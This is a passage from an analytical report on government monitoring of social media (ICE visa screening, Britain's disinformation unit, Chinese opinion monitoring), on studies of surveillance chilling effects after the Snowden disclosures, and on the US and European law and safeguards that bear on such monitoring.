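| ZeroFox | Not public | Licences, $15 million | Announced to staff as protection from doxxing |
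| Leads for arrests | Draft of October 2025 | No award known | None known |

### Visa holders and travellers

Since 2019 the US State Department has required nearly all visa applicants, almost 15 million people a year by its own estimate, to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. This removes one of the hardest steps in monitoring, connecting an account to a legal name. DHS's Automated Targeting System then vets the applications, according to the Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*.

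The government has since widened the practice. In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, and in December it extended the instruction to skilled workers on H-1B visas. The same month, US Customs and Border Protection proposed making social media details compulsory for visitors who travel without a visa, such as most British and French tourists.

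In 2017, an ICE manager told companies that the agency hoped for automated notifications about visa holders' posts that could "ping us as a potential alert". An ICE spokeswoman told ProPublica that nobody had begun to build such a system. ICE also wanted software to predict which visitors would contribute to society and which might commit crimes. It dropped that idea in 2018, after 54 specialists in computing and statistics wrote that no such software could work, and decided to pay human analysts instead.

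The Intercept reports that under both Trump and Biden, a contractor called Giant Oak searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions. Its software ranked people from one to 100 by their relevance to the user's mission, according to documents 404 Media obtained in 2023. An immigration officer who sees a rank of 90 can't easily tell whether the person posted a threat, posted a joke or was confused with someone of the same name.

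Here too, it is easy to read too much into the contract records. Along with the ICE order, Amivero won a $7 million award for "vetting and screening support" from the agency that decides immigration applications. OrangeSlices' *Amivero scores a pair of DHS wins* lists the work as troubleshooting, data entry and maintaining office software, although "vetting and screening" sounds like more monitoring.

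There is little evidence that screening posts works. DHS's inspector general reported in 2017 that the department had run pilot programmes without setting criteria for success. In 2021 the White House budget office refused a DHS request to collect account names on more forms, because the department had not shown that the names would be useful. The case for screening is that visa officers must decide with very little information, and a post openly praising a terrorist attack tells them something important about an applicant. But dangerous applicants are rare, so most automatic alerts would be false, and applicants who intend harm can leave an account off the form.

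Screening can also start with a list of names compiled by an outside group. In 2025 an ICE official testified that investigators had received more than 5,000 names of people involved in campus protests. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred towards Israel. The investigators wrote reports on more than 100 of the people named for the State Department, which can revoke visas.

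This surveillance also affects Americans. When ICE investigators search a traveller's phone, they can download everything in the owner's Facebook and Twitter accounts, including details of friends and relatives who are US citizens. The Brennan Center reports that ICE uses such data to map social networks for further investigations.

### Names in British reports on narratives

The British government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 and used it heavily during the pandemic. The unit and its contractors wrote reports on what people were saying online. The public could not read these reports, but British data protection law lets people ask for the information an organisation holds about them, and several public figures did.

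The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published the results in *Ministry of Truth* (2023). Reports by the unit, its contractors and a related team in the Cabinet Office mentioned the MPs David Davis and Caroline Lucas and the journalists Peter Hitchens and Julia Hartley-Brewer. Later that year the *Daily Telegraph* reported on similar records about two academics, Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Alexandre de Figueiredo of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. All six had criticised some part of the government's pandemic policy.

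The government replied that the units had studied trends and narratives in public posts without targeting individuals, and that staff were forbidden to refer posts by journalists or MPs to the platforms. This may well be true. An analyst can easily name Davis in a report on criticism of epidemic modelling without following his account. But the department that files the report still holds a record of a politician's opinions. Access requests show only whether the people who make them are named, so nobody outside government knows how many names the reports contain.

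In 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team, but its work still extended beyond foreign states. Emails that a US House of Representatives committee released in 2025 show that British officials alerted TikTok during the August 2024 riots to posts they found concerning, including claims of "two-tier" policing. Some posts in those weeks were dangerous, since rioters were attacking hotels that housed asylum seekers. But the claim that the police treat some groups more leniently than others is a political opinion, and many people who took no part in the riots hold it.

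The team still operates in 2026. Its privacy notice, which includes an admission about political opinions, is more candid than the government's answers in 2023. The evidence against the team is modest compared with the evidence against ICE. The disclosed papers describe opinions and occasionally the people who expressed them, but no document has shown the team compiling home addresses or sending officers to anyone's home.

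### China's opinion monitors, at home and abroad

Chinese officials treat opinion monitoring as an ordinary part of administration. Local governments, police forces and state companies pay for regular reports on public complaints. *The Beijing News* estimated in 2013 that two million people worked in opinion monitoring, and described their job as compiling reports for decision-makers rather than deleting posts. A mayor can use the reports to learn about a polluted river, and the police can use them to find out who is organising a protest about it.

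For the *Washington Post*, Cadell (2021) reviewed hundreds of Chinese bidding documents and contracts, some of which were for monitoring foreigners. A state media organisation paid about $320,000 for software that mined Twitter and Facebook to build a database of foreign journalists and academics. The Beijing police paid $216,000 for a program to analyse Western discussion of Hong Kong and Taiwan. The police program could be used to study only narratives, but the media organisation's software was designed to record individuals.

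AI companies have since found customers trying to build such tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for what they called an overseas public opinion assistant. The software was meant to collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and look for discussion of protests about human rights in China. The users claimed that its reports went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this, and the users had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to sell the software.

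That October the company described further cases. One user asked for help planning a social media "probe" that would scan foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a model that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A third tried to find out who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. Like the requests for bids, these cases are evidence of what somebody wanted. OpenAI saw people drafting plans and asking questions, but had no evidence that anyone had put either system into operation.

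In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese supplier of monitoring tools. The documents indicated that the company had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied having built psychological profiling tools.

### From a narrative to a name

Suppose a French official wants to know how common the message "sanctions only hurt Europe" has become. A daily total, say 4,000 posts, would be enough, and the software could delete the posts after counting them. The post by the engineer in Lyon would be one of the 4,000. Several separate decisions could lead from counting her post to keeping a file on her.

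Someone has to keep at least a sample of posts to measure how often the software is wrong. Those posts can be traced to the people who wrote them, either by account name or by searching for the wording. The sample can be small, however, and reviewers can delete it when they have finished.

Analysts can link an account to a person through a subpoena, facial recognition, a visa form or a matching username on another site. Linking adds its own errors to the classifier's. In the hypothetical classifier described earlier, 67 per cent of flagged posts really expressed the narrative. If the analyst then finds the right person 90 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of the files (0.67 × 0.9) will correctly describe someone who promoted it. The other 40 per cent will contain the wrong post, the wrong person or both.

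A region or city is precise enough to show where a rumour is spreading. But ICE asked for "a specific location of the subject", which is useful only for physically finding that person.

**Scoring individuals.** When software scores a person rather than the text of a post, the score carries over into later decisions about that person. The score also omits the reasons behind it. Baltimore police, for example, received warnings of physical threats that were based on follower counts.

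An analyst may know that a flag is only a hint, but the agent or visa officer who receives the name may not see the analyst's doubts. Once another agency has a copy of the file, the analyst can't withdraw it.

None of these steps is wrong in itself. If someone posts an officer's address and threatens to come with a gun, the police need a name and a location within minutes, and it would be negligent not to pass them on. The threat justifies that search, and the police would have the same grounds if the post had praised ICE. A programme that starts from negative references will mostly pick up people who have only complained, and every further step increases the harm a mistake does to them.

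The effects can also outlast the investigation. ICE closed its case on Streever within days. But the notice its agents left at his house warns that receiving it "will be taken into consideration" if he continues to be involved in the crimes it lists, though the government never showed that he was involved in any.

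## Whether being monitored changes what people say

A chilling effect occurs when people say or read less than they lawfully could because they think someone is watching them. Suppose the engineer in Lyon learns that government software sorts posts about sanctions, and next winter she doesn't post about her gas bill. There is no record of the unwritten post, so it is hard to count. The Benton Institute's *Snowden’s disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* describes the same difficulty with conversations that never happened.

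People may be wrong about whether monitoring has changed what they say. Someone who posts less might blame surveillance when she is really tired of arguing with strangers, or she might not notice that she has become more careful. Researchers have therefore compared behaviour they can count, such as searches and page views, before and after people learned of a surveillance programme.

### Wikipedia before and after June 2013

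On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether news of government surveillance put people off reading about terrorism. It used 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles included "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and countries such as Pakistan. People viewed them 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, so most of the topics did not strike people as very risky.

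Average monthly views fell by 19 per cent after the disclosures. That could happen without any chilling effect if readership was already shrinking, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the immediate jump or drop. β₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards.

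The model first estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total. But the article on Hamas distorted the figures, because it drew 1.2 million views during the Gaza war of July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Without it, the drop was 693,617 views, or 24 per cent, and monthly growth of 41,421 views turned into a monthly decline of 26,092.

Total traffic to English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent in the same month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that could be due to the disclosures. Penney also ran the model on articles about less sensitive subjects.

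| Articles | Immediate change, June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---|
| Terrorism, the 30 rated most sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No |

This comparison supports Penney less firmly than the last column suggests. Finding a statistically significant fall in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ, and the first two rows are only 7 points apart. The gap widened to 18 points (25 against 7 per cent) when Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other.

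### The dispute in court

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's study in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine the study. Each expert worked for one side, but their exchange tested the study much more rigorously than most academic reviews would have.

Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, so readers' interest in bombs may simply have been fading by June.

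Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that the model tests for a change in June and does not require a peak in May. Penney also objected that the four articles Salzberg singled out (Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan) were among the least sensitive, and showed that views of the 23 most sensitive articles fell. This answers the complaint about individual articles but not the one about the Boston bombing, because the most sensitive articles include "car bomb" and "improvised explosive device", which people would look up after a bombing.

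The article on ammonium nitrate had 138,363 views in April 2013. Penney treated this as an outlier and replaced it with 49,316, the average of March and May, after which the article's views fitted the theory. Salzberg objected that the count was not an error. An explosion of ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, had killed 15 people that April, which probably explains the interest. Replacing the figure hides the most obvious rival explanation for the later fall in views, that interest in the explosion faded.

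Salzberg also objected, in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), that Penney's article counts left out mobile phones, whose share of Wikipedia views grew from about 12 to 32 per cent during the study. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a Signpost review that otherwise praised the study's method, had noted the same omission. An article with a constant total readership would have gone from 88 desktop views in every 100 to 68, a loss of 23 per cent. This gradual shift can't have caused a sudden drop in one month, but it could account for much of the later decline. It doesn't explain why the security articles, which Penney also counted without phones, showed no such decline.

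At least one of Salzberg's objections is weak. He complained that half of the monthly totals fell outside the model's 95 per cent confidence band. Such a band usually shows the uncertainty in the trend line, and individual months can often fall outside it even if the model is sound.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the effect lasted. Penney's data end in August 2014, when views were still declining. Salzberg added figures from July 2015 to November 2018, made a rough correction for mobile views, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. Terrorist attacks in those years drew readers back, which could have masked some continuing reluctance. Still, the figures fit a modest effect that faded better than a permanent one, and the Boston bombing could explain part of that modest effect.

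### Searches on Google

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's index of search volume to study the same disclosures. They followed 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing topics that volunteers had drawn up, and Google's 50 top searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with friends.

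Marthews and Tucker estimated how far searches for risky terms fell after 6 June compared with searches for safe ones, allowing for each term's usual popularity and for weekly changes. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13, which they describe as a fall of roughly 10 per cent. The fall was larger in the United States (3.3 points) than elsewhere (1.9). Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States.

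They also repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the disclosures had come that June, and found no effect. This makes the summer holidays an unlikely explanation, which Penney's study was less able to rule out. Few people switched to a more private search engine, either. DuckDuckGo was the best known, and its traffic was only 0.4 per cent of Google's at the end of 2013.

However, the choice of safe terms may have exaggerated the effect. A term could be among 2013's top searches because it became popular that autumn, as the name of a new phone might. Searches for it would then rise after June whatever people thought of the NSA, and searches for the risky terms would seem to fall by comparison. The test on 2012 would not reveal this, because the safe terms weren't chosen for their popularity in that year. This can't be the whole explanation, since searches for the risky terms also fell in absolute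 terms.

According to Salzberg, a 2017 version of the paper that adjusts for more variables appears to find a smaller effect that is no longer statistically significant. There is also little evidence on how long the effect lasts. The Google data stop at the end of 2013, and Penney describes a study of Microsoft's Bing by Sören Preibusch in which changes in behaviour "faded quickly".

### Who speaks when the government may be watching

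Monitoring may affect posting differently from reading and searching, which are private. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University tested its effect on posting in an experiment published in 2016. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that she showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. She told some of them that the government might be monitoring them.

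Stoycheff studied how government surveillance alters people's tendency to keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them, which the "spiral of silence" theory describes, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. Under surveillance, participants who supported or merely tolerated it were more willing to speak if they thought they were in the majority and less willing if they thought they were in the minority. The pattern was clearest among supporters and weaker among those who tolerated surveillance. Together, the two groups made up most of the sample.

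If this result holds outside the experiment, monitoring could change which opinions people express without much changing how many posts they write. A researcher who counted only total posts would then miss the decline in minority views. A survey asking whether people object to surveillance could also miss it, because the people who conformed most in the experiment supported surveillance.

The sample was small for such a detailed result. The 255 participants fell into six groups, based on three attitudes to surveillance and whether they received the warning, with an average of about 42 people in each. Stoycheff could decide who saw the warning but not who supported surveillance, so some other difference between supporters and opponents might explain the pattern. Commenting on an invented post also carries little of the risk that a visa applicant or a union organiser might see in commenting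 on a real one.

An earlier experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney summarises, found little sign of chilling. The risk that embarrassing information would become public barely changed what participants did. The experiment involved exposure to other people rather than monitoring by the state, so it isn't a failed replication of Stoycheff's study. Participants also chose whether to accept publicity, and those who accepted it may already have been inclined to behave as others expected.

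### What people say about their own silence

In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 86 per cent of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA disclosures in person, but only 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them there. The Week's *Poll* reports that users were especially reluctant if their friends disagreed with them, so surveillance alone can't explain the gap. Many people who would argue with a friend over dinner don't want to do it in front of colleagues and relatives, whether or not officials are reading. Pew also asked what people were willing to do, which may differ from what they did.

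The writers' organisation PEN came closer to asking about motive in a survey in November 2013. Marthews and Tucker report that 28 per cent of the American members who responded had censored themselves because of the disclosures. The share among all writers was probably lower. PEN campaigns for free expression, so its members are likely to care more than most writers about surveillance, and members affected by surveillance had more reason to reply.

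Fear can also bias a survey in the opposite direction. A foreign student who has deleted her posts to protect her visa has good reason not to tell a stranger about it, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Press reports and court papers have a similar gap, because people who quietly comply are much harder to find. Paigelynn Gonyea, the content creator in Syracuse, became known because she refused when agents asked her to delete a post.

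Monitoring might also encourage some people to speak. If a woman stays off a platform because strangers threaten her there, removing their accounts could bring her back, and people might be more willing to join a public debate with fewer fake accounts. The Pew result makes this plausible because it suggests that other users also keep people quiet. But none of these studies measured whether people spoke more after a platform acted against harassment or manipulation. The participants in Stoycheff's study who became readier to speak were those who believed that most people agreed with them, which is different from feeling safer. People can also approve of surveillance and still watch what they say, as supporters of surveillance did in Stoycheff's study, so the half of Americans who told Pew in July 2013 that they approved of the NSA's programmes may still have censored themselves.

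### From the NSA to misinformation monitors

The government monitoring in these studies was all general surveillance. None of the studies tested what people do when they learn that software is looking for false stories or influence operations, and the effect could be smaller or larger than that of NSA surveillance.

The effect could be smaller because few people have heard of Viginum or Britain's National Security Online Information Team, and people can't be deterred by monitoring they don't know about. The Snowden disclosures, by contrast, were front-page news for months. By 2014, 87 per cent of American adults had heard something about the government collecting data on calls and emails, according to a Pew survey that Penney cites.

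On the other hand, monitoring could deter people more if it singles them out. Tucker and Alex Marthews explain in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that open surveillance of one person is a clearer sign of official interest than mass collection. A driver may panic on seeing a police car but give little thought to the NSA. By this reasoning, a daily count of posts about sanctions should deter the engineer in Lyon much less than a letter telling her that an analyst had flagged her account. A visit like those ICE agents made to the agency's critics should deter her most.

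A fall in the number of posts would be hard to interpret. Most false statements are legal, so if a man stops inventing stories about vaccines because he thinks someone is watching, his silence fits the definition of a chilling effect, though supporters of monitoring would count it as a success. To separate lost misinformation from other lost speech, researchers would have to examine what kinds of posts disappeared, using labels that people often dispute.

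Researchers could use recent American visa rules to measure the effect of a programme that singles people out. In 2025 the United States told student visa applicants to make their profiles public, six months before it told skilled workers to do the same, so researchers could compare the two groups during that gap. They would need to follow accounts that were already public, since the rule made others visible, and count deleted posts as well as new ones. They would also need to account for the government's pursuit of campus protesters that year, which gave foreign students another reason to keep quiet.

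## What the law permits and which safeguards exist

Officials who monitor social media say that civil servants may read public posts because anyone may. Critics answer that collecting, storing and analysing posts in bulk reveals far more than any single post, and that people who know they are being monitored will hold back lawful speech.

The officials are right about a single post. When the engineer in Lyon complained about her gas bill on X, she could expect strangers to read the post, and it would be odd if a newspaper could quote her but an energy ministry could not. Officials who never looked at public posts would also miss threats against their staff and false rumours about taxes.

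Their argument weakens as the software gathers more posts. Suppose that one user in ten supports a certain party, and that each of a woman's twenty posts is 1.3 times as likely to come from a supporter as from anyone else. A single post raises the probability that she is a supporter from 10 to about 13 per cent. All twenty raise it to about 95 per cent, if each is independent evidence, even though she never published which party she supports. The posts probably aren't independent, since people return to the same subjects, so the software's estimate would also be too high if it treated them as independent.

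The claim that monitoring deters speech has weaker support. Studies of the Snowden disclosures suggest a modest effect that faded, and none tested software that detects misinformation. Critics therefore have a good case against keeping files on named people, much stronger than their case against compiling daily totals.

### Why Americans struggle to challenge monitoring

American courts often dismiss challenges to government monitoring without deciding whether it was lawful, because the person suing must first show that it harmed them or threatens to. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court considered an Army programme that collected information about civilian protest, largely from newspapers and public meetings, and stored some of it in a computer. The plaintiffs said the programme deterred dissent. The Court ruled five to four that courts could not hear the claim, because a subjective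 "chill" is not a substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

The Court did not declare the Army's programme lawful. But under the ruling, people who suspect that an agency is watching them need evidence of what it did with their posts, and the agency usually holds that evidence.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it similarly difficult for people to sue when a platform removes their posts after officials contact it. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about the pandemic and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had both linked a particular official's request to a particular restriction on their posts and shown that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts.

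The Court did not decide in *Murthy* whether officials may ask platforms to remove misinformation, though people often describe the ruling as allowing it. Four weeks earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. An official's tip to a platform is therefore probably lawful if it isn't backed by a threat, but a user who suspects a threat would need the correspondence to prove it.

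On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, which forbids federal officials to engage in or fund conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge an American citizen's speech. He also told the attorney general to investigate what agencies had done in the previous four years. Unconstitutional conduct was already unlawful, so the order changed the government's priorities more than the law. It does not ban reading or storing people's posts, and it refers to citizens, not visa holders. ICE signed its current monitoring contract eight months after the order.

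The administration has also used immigration law against people who work on misinformation. Under a 2025 policy, the State Department can refuse entry to foreigners it considers "complicit in censoring Americans", and lawful residents could face deportation. Poynter (2026) reports that the department sanctioned five people, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The work at issue includes fact-checking and disinformation research, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*.

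In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the policy, as Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports. Although the administration objects to officials judging opinions, Judge James Boasberg found that its policy appeared to discriminate against one viewpoint, because it mostly affected people who want platforms to moderate more.

### The unions' suit over visa holders

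The most important current test of *Laird* is a suit that three unions, including the United Automobile Workers, filed in October 2025. They allege that the State Department and DHS search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the administration dislikes, and threaten their right to stay in the country.

In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York replies for the government that no single surveillance programme exists. The memorandum argues that the unions have combined separate actions by several agencies, and that *Murthy* requires the unions to tie each harm to a particular agency's act. It also cites *Laird* against members who fear consequences but have not suffered any, and argues that Congress reserved disputes over deportation for the immigration courts.

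Some of the evidence suggests a narrower practice than the unions describe. Under a March 2025 State Department cable, consular officers can't revoke a visa on suspicion alone and need specific information that the holder is ineligible under a particular provision. The agency that decides immigration applications reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, far too few to cover every visa holder. But that figure covers only one agency's completed checks, so it doesn't show how many accounts the government's software scanned.

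In one set of answers to the unions' survey of their members, 471 people, including 254 American citizens, said they had changed their behaviour because of the monitoring. The U.S. Attorney argues that these citizens misunderstood a programme that doesn't apply to them. That is a reasonable objection to letting them sue, but if their answers are accurate, monitoring aimed at foreigners also led people it did not cover to say less.

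The survey is imperfect evidence of how common this is, because many respondents had not heard of the programme until the questionnaire described it, and the unions had an interest in the result.

Government lawyers also asked how a member's silence about Israel or President Trump could harm a union's work. EFF, which represents the unions, says that some members stopped sharing union content or avoided rallies, and that one was too afraid to report a claim for unpaid wages. These accounts are anonymous and come from one side, but they describe the kind of loss that unions exist to prevent, such as unpaid wages.

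On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026) quotes his finding that it is "objectively reasonable that noncitizens would limit their expression of disfavored viewpoints", for which he pointed to the government's heavily publicised immigration crackdown. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Laird*, who could name no penalty the Army had threatened, a visa holder can lose the right to live in the country.

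The judge has decided only that the unions may sue. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public record of the case, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, still listed no winner and no relief.

In an earlier challenge to visa screening, two documentary film organisations sued over the rule that applicants must list their social media accounts. The judge in *Doc Society v. Blinken* (2023) dismissed the case because Congress and the president have wide discretion over immigration. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2025 on different grounds, because the organisations had not shown how a ruling in their favour would repair the harm they described.

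### The suit over ICE's anonymous critics

*Laird* is less of an obstacle to a lawsuit when the government demands the name behind a particular account. On 16 November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X. *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors had issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms in an inquiry they called "Investigation 18". The ACLU wants the court to stop the inquiry for these four users and everyone else whose identity prosecutors seek.

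American courts give grand juries wide freedom to investigate, but the Supreme Court said in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that an investigation conducted in bad faith would raise very different issues. The ACLU therefore argues that prosecutors are acting in bad faith, to gather intelligence on critics and retaliate against them. ICE told Robinson that it investigates "all credible threats" and denied trying to suppress free speech.

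The posts differ in how threatening they are. According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), one plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting in New York that involved the agency, and another, a student, swore at ICE, DHS and Trump. American law protects political exaggeration but not true threats. An investigator might reasonably read the first user's other posts to judge whether this one was a true threat. It is much harder to see what crime the student's post could suggest. The government must respond by 14 December, and Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

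Before it turned to grand juries, DHS relied on administrative subpoenas and often withdrew them when somebody objected. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* describes a person who had emailed an ICE lawyer and who dropped a legal challenge after DHS withdrew its demand. The person's lawyer knew of five such cases. A withdrawal protects one user but prevents a ruling that might protect others. This user also received no assurance that DHS had made no other demands.

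The ACLU says the government moved to grand juries because of this resistance. Grand juries work in secret, so fewer users may learn that anyone has asked for their names. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Doe v. Mullin* (2026) describes a separate suit, begun in May, against the administrative demands.

Another case could show the concrete harm that *Laird* requires, if the plaintiffs can prove that government records affected the people they describe. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued DHS over its records on protesters and people who observe immigration arrests. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they allege that DHS stored the records in its Automated Targeting System and retaliated by revoking people's membership of faster airport screening schemes.

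### What European law says about an inferred opinion

European data protection law applies as soon as an organisation collects personal data, so a user can complain without showing that the collection affected her. The GDPR classes political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership as special categories of data, which organisations may process only if one of a short list of exceptions applies.

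A monitoring system usually infers people's opinions. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the special protection for sensitive data covers information that others can only deduce. The case concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published officials' declarations of interests, which named some officials' partners, so readers could infer those officials' sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the deduction is correct. If software wrongly labels the engineer in Lyon pro-Kremlin, the label is still sensitive data about her.

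One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". The engineer made her complaint about sanctions public, but not a score for her politics. In a 2024 case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the court held that his public remark about his sexual orientation did not allow the company to use other data about it for advertising. By the same reasoning, the engineer's post would not permit an organisation to gather more material about her politics from other sources.

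Other exceptions allow research, and allow work in the substantial public interest if it is done under a law that contains safeguards. Researchers still face limits on how they use the results, as the Belgian fine against EU DisinfoLab showed.

The GDPR does not cover national security, so governments have more freedom to monitor people for that purpose. But the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind France and Britain, has limited the state's freedom to use information just because it is public. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) it held that public information can become part of a person's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) it ruled against the British police, whose extremism database recorded an elderly peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations. The campaigner had no convictions, and the police had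 no definite time limit for deleting the records.

### The rules for Viginum

A 2021 decree let the French agency Viginum collect public posts automatically. The government issued the decree after consulting the national data protection authority, the CNIL. Viginum's legal definition of foreign digital interference excludes ordinary political argument from its monitoring, though this may not always hold in practice.

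An ethics and scientific committee follows the agency's work and reports on it. A member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs the committee. It can question what the agency has done and recommend changes, but it does not approve each operation in advance. This makes it a stronger check on a gradual change in the agency's purpose than on a single bad decision.

The rules are also easy to loosen, because they are set by decree, which the government can amend without a vote in parliament. The decree of February 2026 loosened them. This helps Viginum catch operations that start on small platforms, but it also lets the agency monitor more people's posts.

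### Access for researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two ways to get the data they need to check the findings of platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Researchers at universities or non-profit groups who study systemic risks, which include threats to elections and public debate, can ask a platform for data that is already public. For internal data, such as records of what a platform's software recommended, researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator. They must disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they are independent of commercial interests.

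Researchers' access to internal data opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that the right of access has some force, but it is of limited help during an election campaign if researchers can use it only after a regulator has spent years investigating.

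Wider access also creates risks for users, because a researcher who can download posts to look for an influence operation can also classify the people who wrote them by religion or politics. The requirement to protect the data therefore matters, even if it slows the work.

### The British position

Britain kept most of the GDPR after it left the EU, including the special protection for political opinions and the right of access to one's own personal data, which critics of pandemic policy used. The government's monitoring team relies on its public duties as the legal basis for its work.

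A separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covers covert surveillance of particular people. According to the government's code of practice, an official who glances at a public profile usually needs no authorisation, but one who secretly and repeatedly returns to it to build up a picture of someone's life may need it. An independent commissioner inspects how public bodies use these powers. The distinction matches the difference between reading and compiling fairly well, but it relies on officials to notice when their reading has become surveillance. Software that collects everyone's posts at once does not fit neatly into either category.

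British researchers lack the access to platform data that the Digital Services Act provides. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar access by regulation, but does not itself give researchers a right to it.

### What each safeguard prevents and what it costs

Every safeguard limits some error or abuse, and most also let some operations escape.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Who uses it | What it can miss |
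|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in place of names | Files on people who only voiced an opinion | Clemson's researchers, for most of their Zelenskyy study | Which accounts work together, and who runs them |
| Short retention | Old posts becoming dossiers | Britain's monitoring team | Slow or intermittent campaigns |
| Limits to foreign operations | Use against domestic critics | Viginum | Concealed domestic campaigns |
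| Human review | Action on sarcasm, quotation or coincidence | Large platforms | Operations that reviewers have no time to reach |
| Control accounts | Mistaking ordinary habits for coordination | Pantè and colleagues | Operators who behave like ordinary users |
| Published error rates | Untested claims of accuracy | Meta | Accounts that a more cautious setting ignores |
| Notice and appeal | Mistakes that nobody corrects | Platforms in the EU | Operators who learn how they were caught |
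| Independent audit | Hidden criteria and changes of purpose | Platforms in the EU | Very little |

The simplest safeguard when measuring how far a story has spread is to record only totals. Totals do not help trace the people behind the story, so a monitoring team that also does that work needs a rule for when an analyst may move from totals to individual accounts.

Deleting posts early can destroy evidence of an influence campaign, and the Chinese campaign against American data centres is the clearest example. An agency that deleted raw posts after three months would have lost the fake accounts' January posts by the end of April, well before OpenAI or X announced anything. An agency can reduce this loss by keeping the posts that belong to a documented investigation and deleting the rest, but only if it opens the investigation before the posts are deleted.

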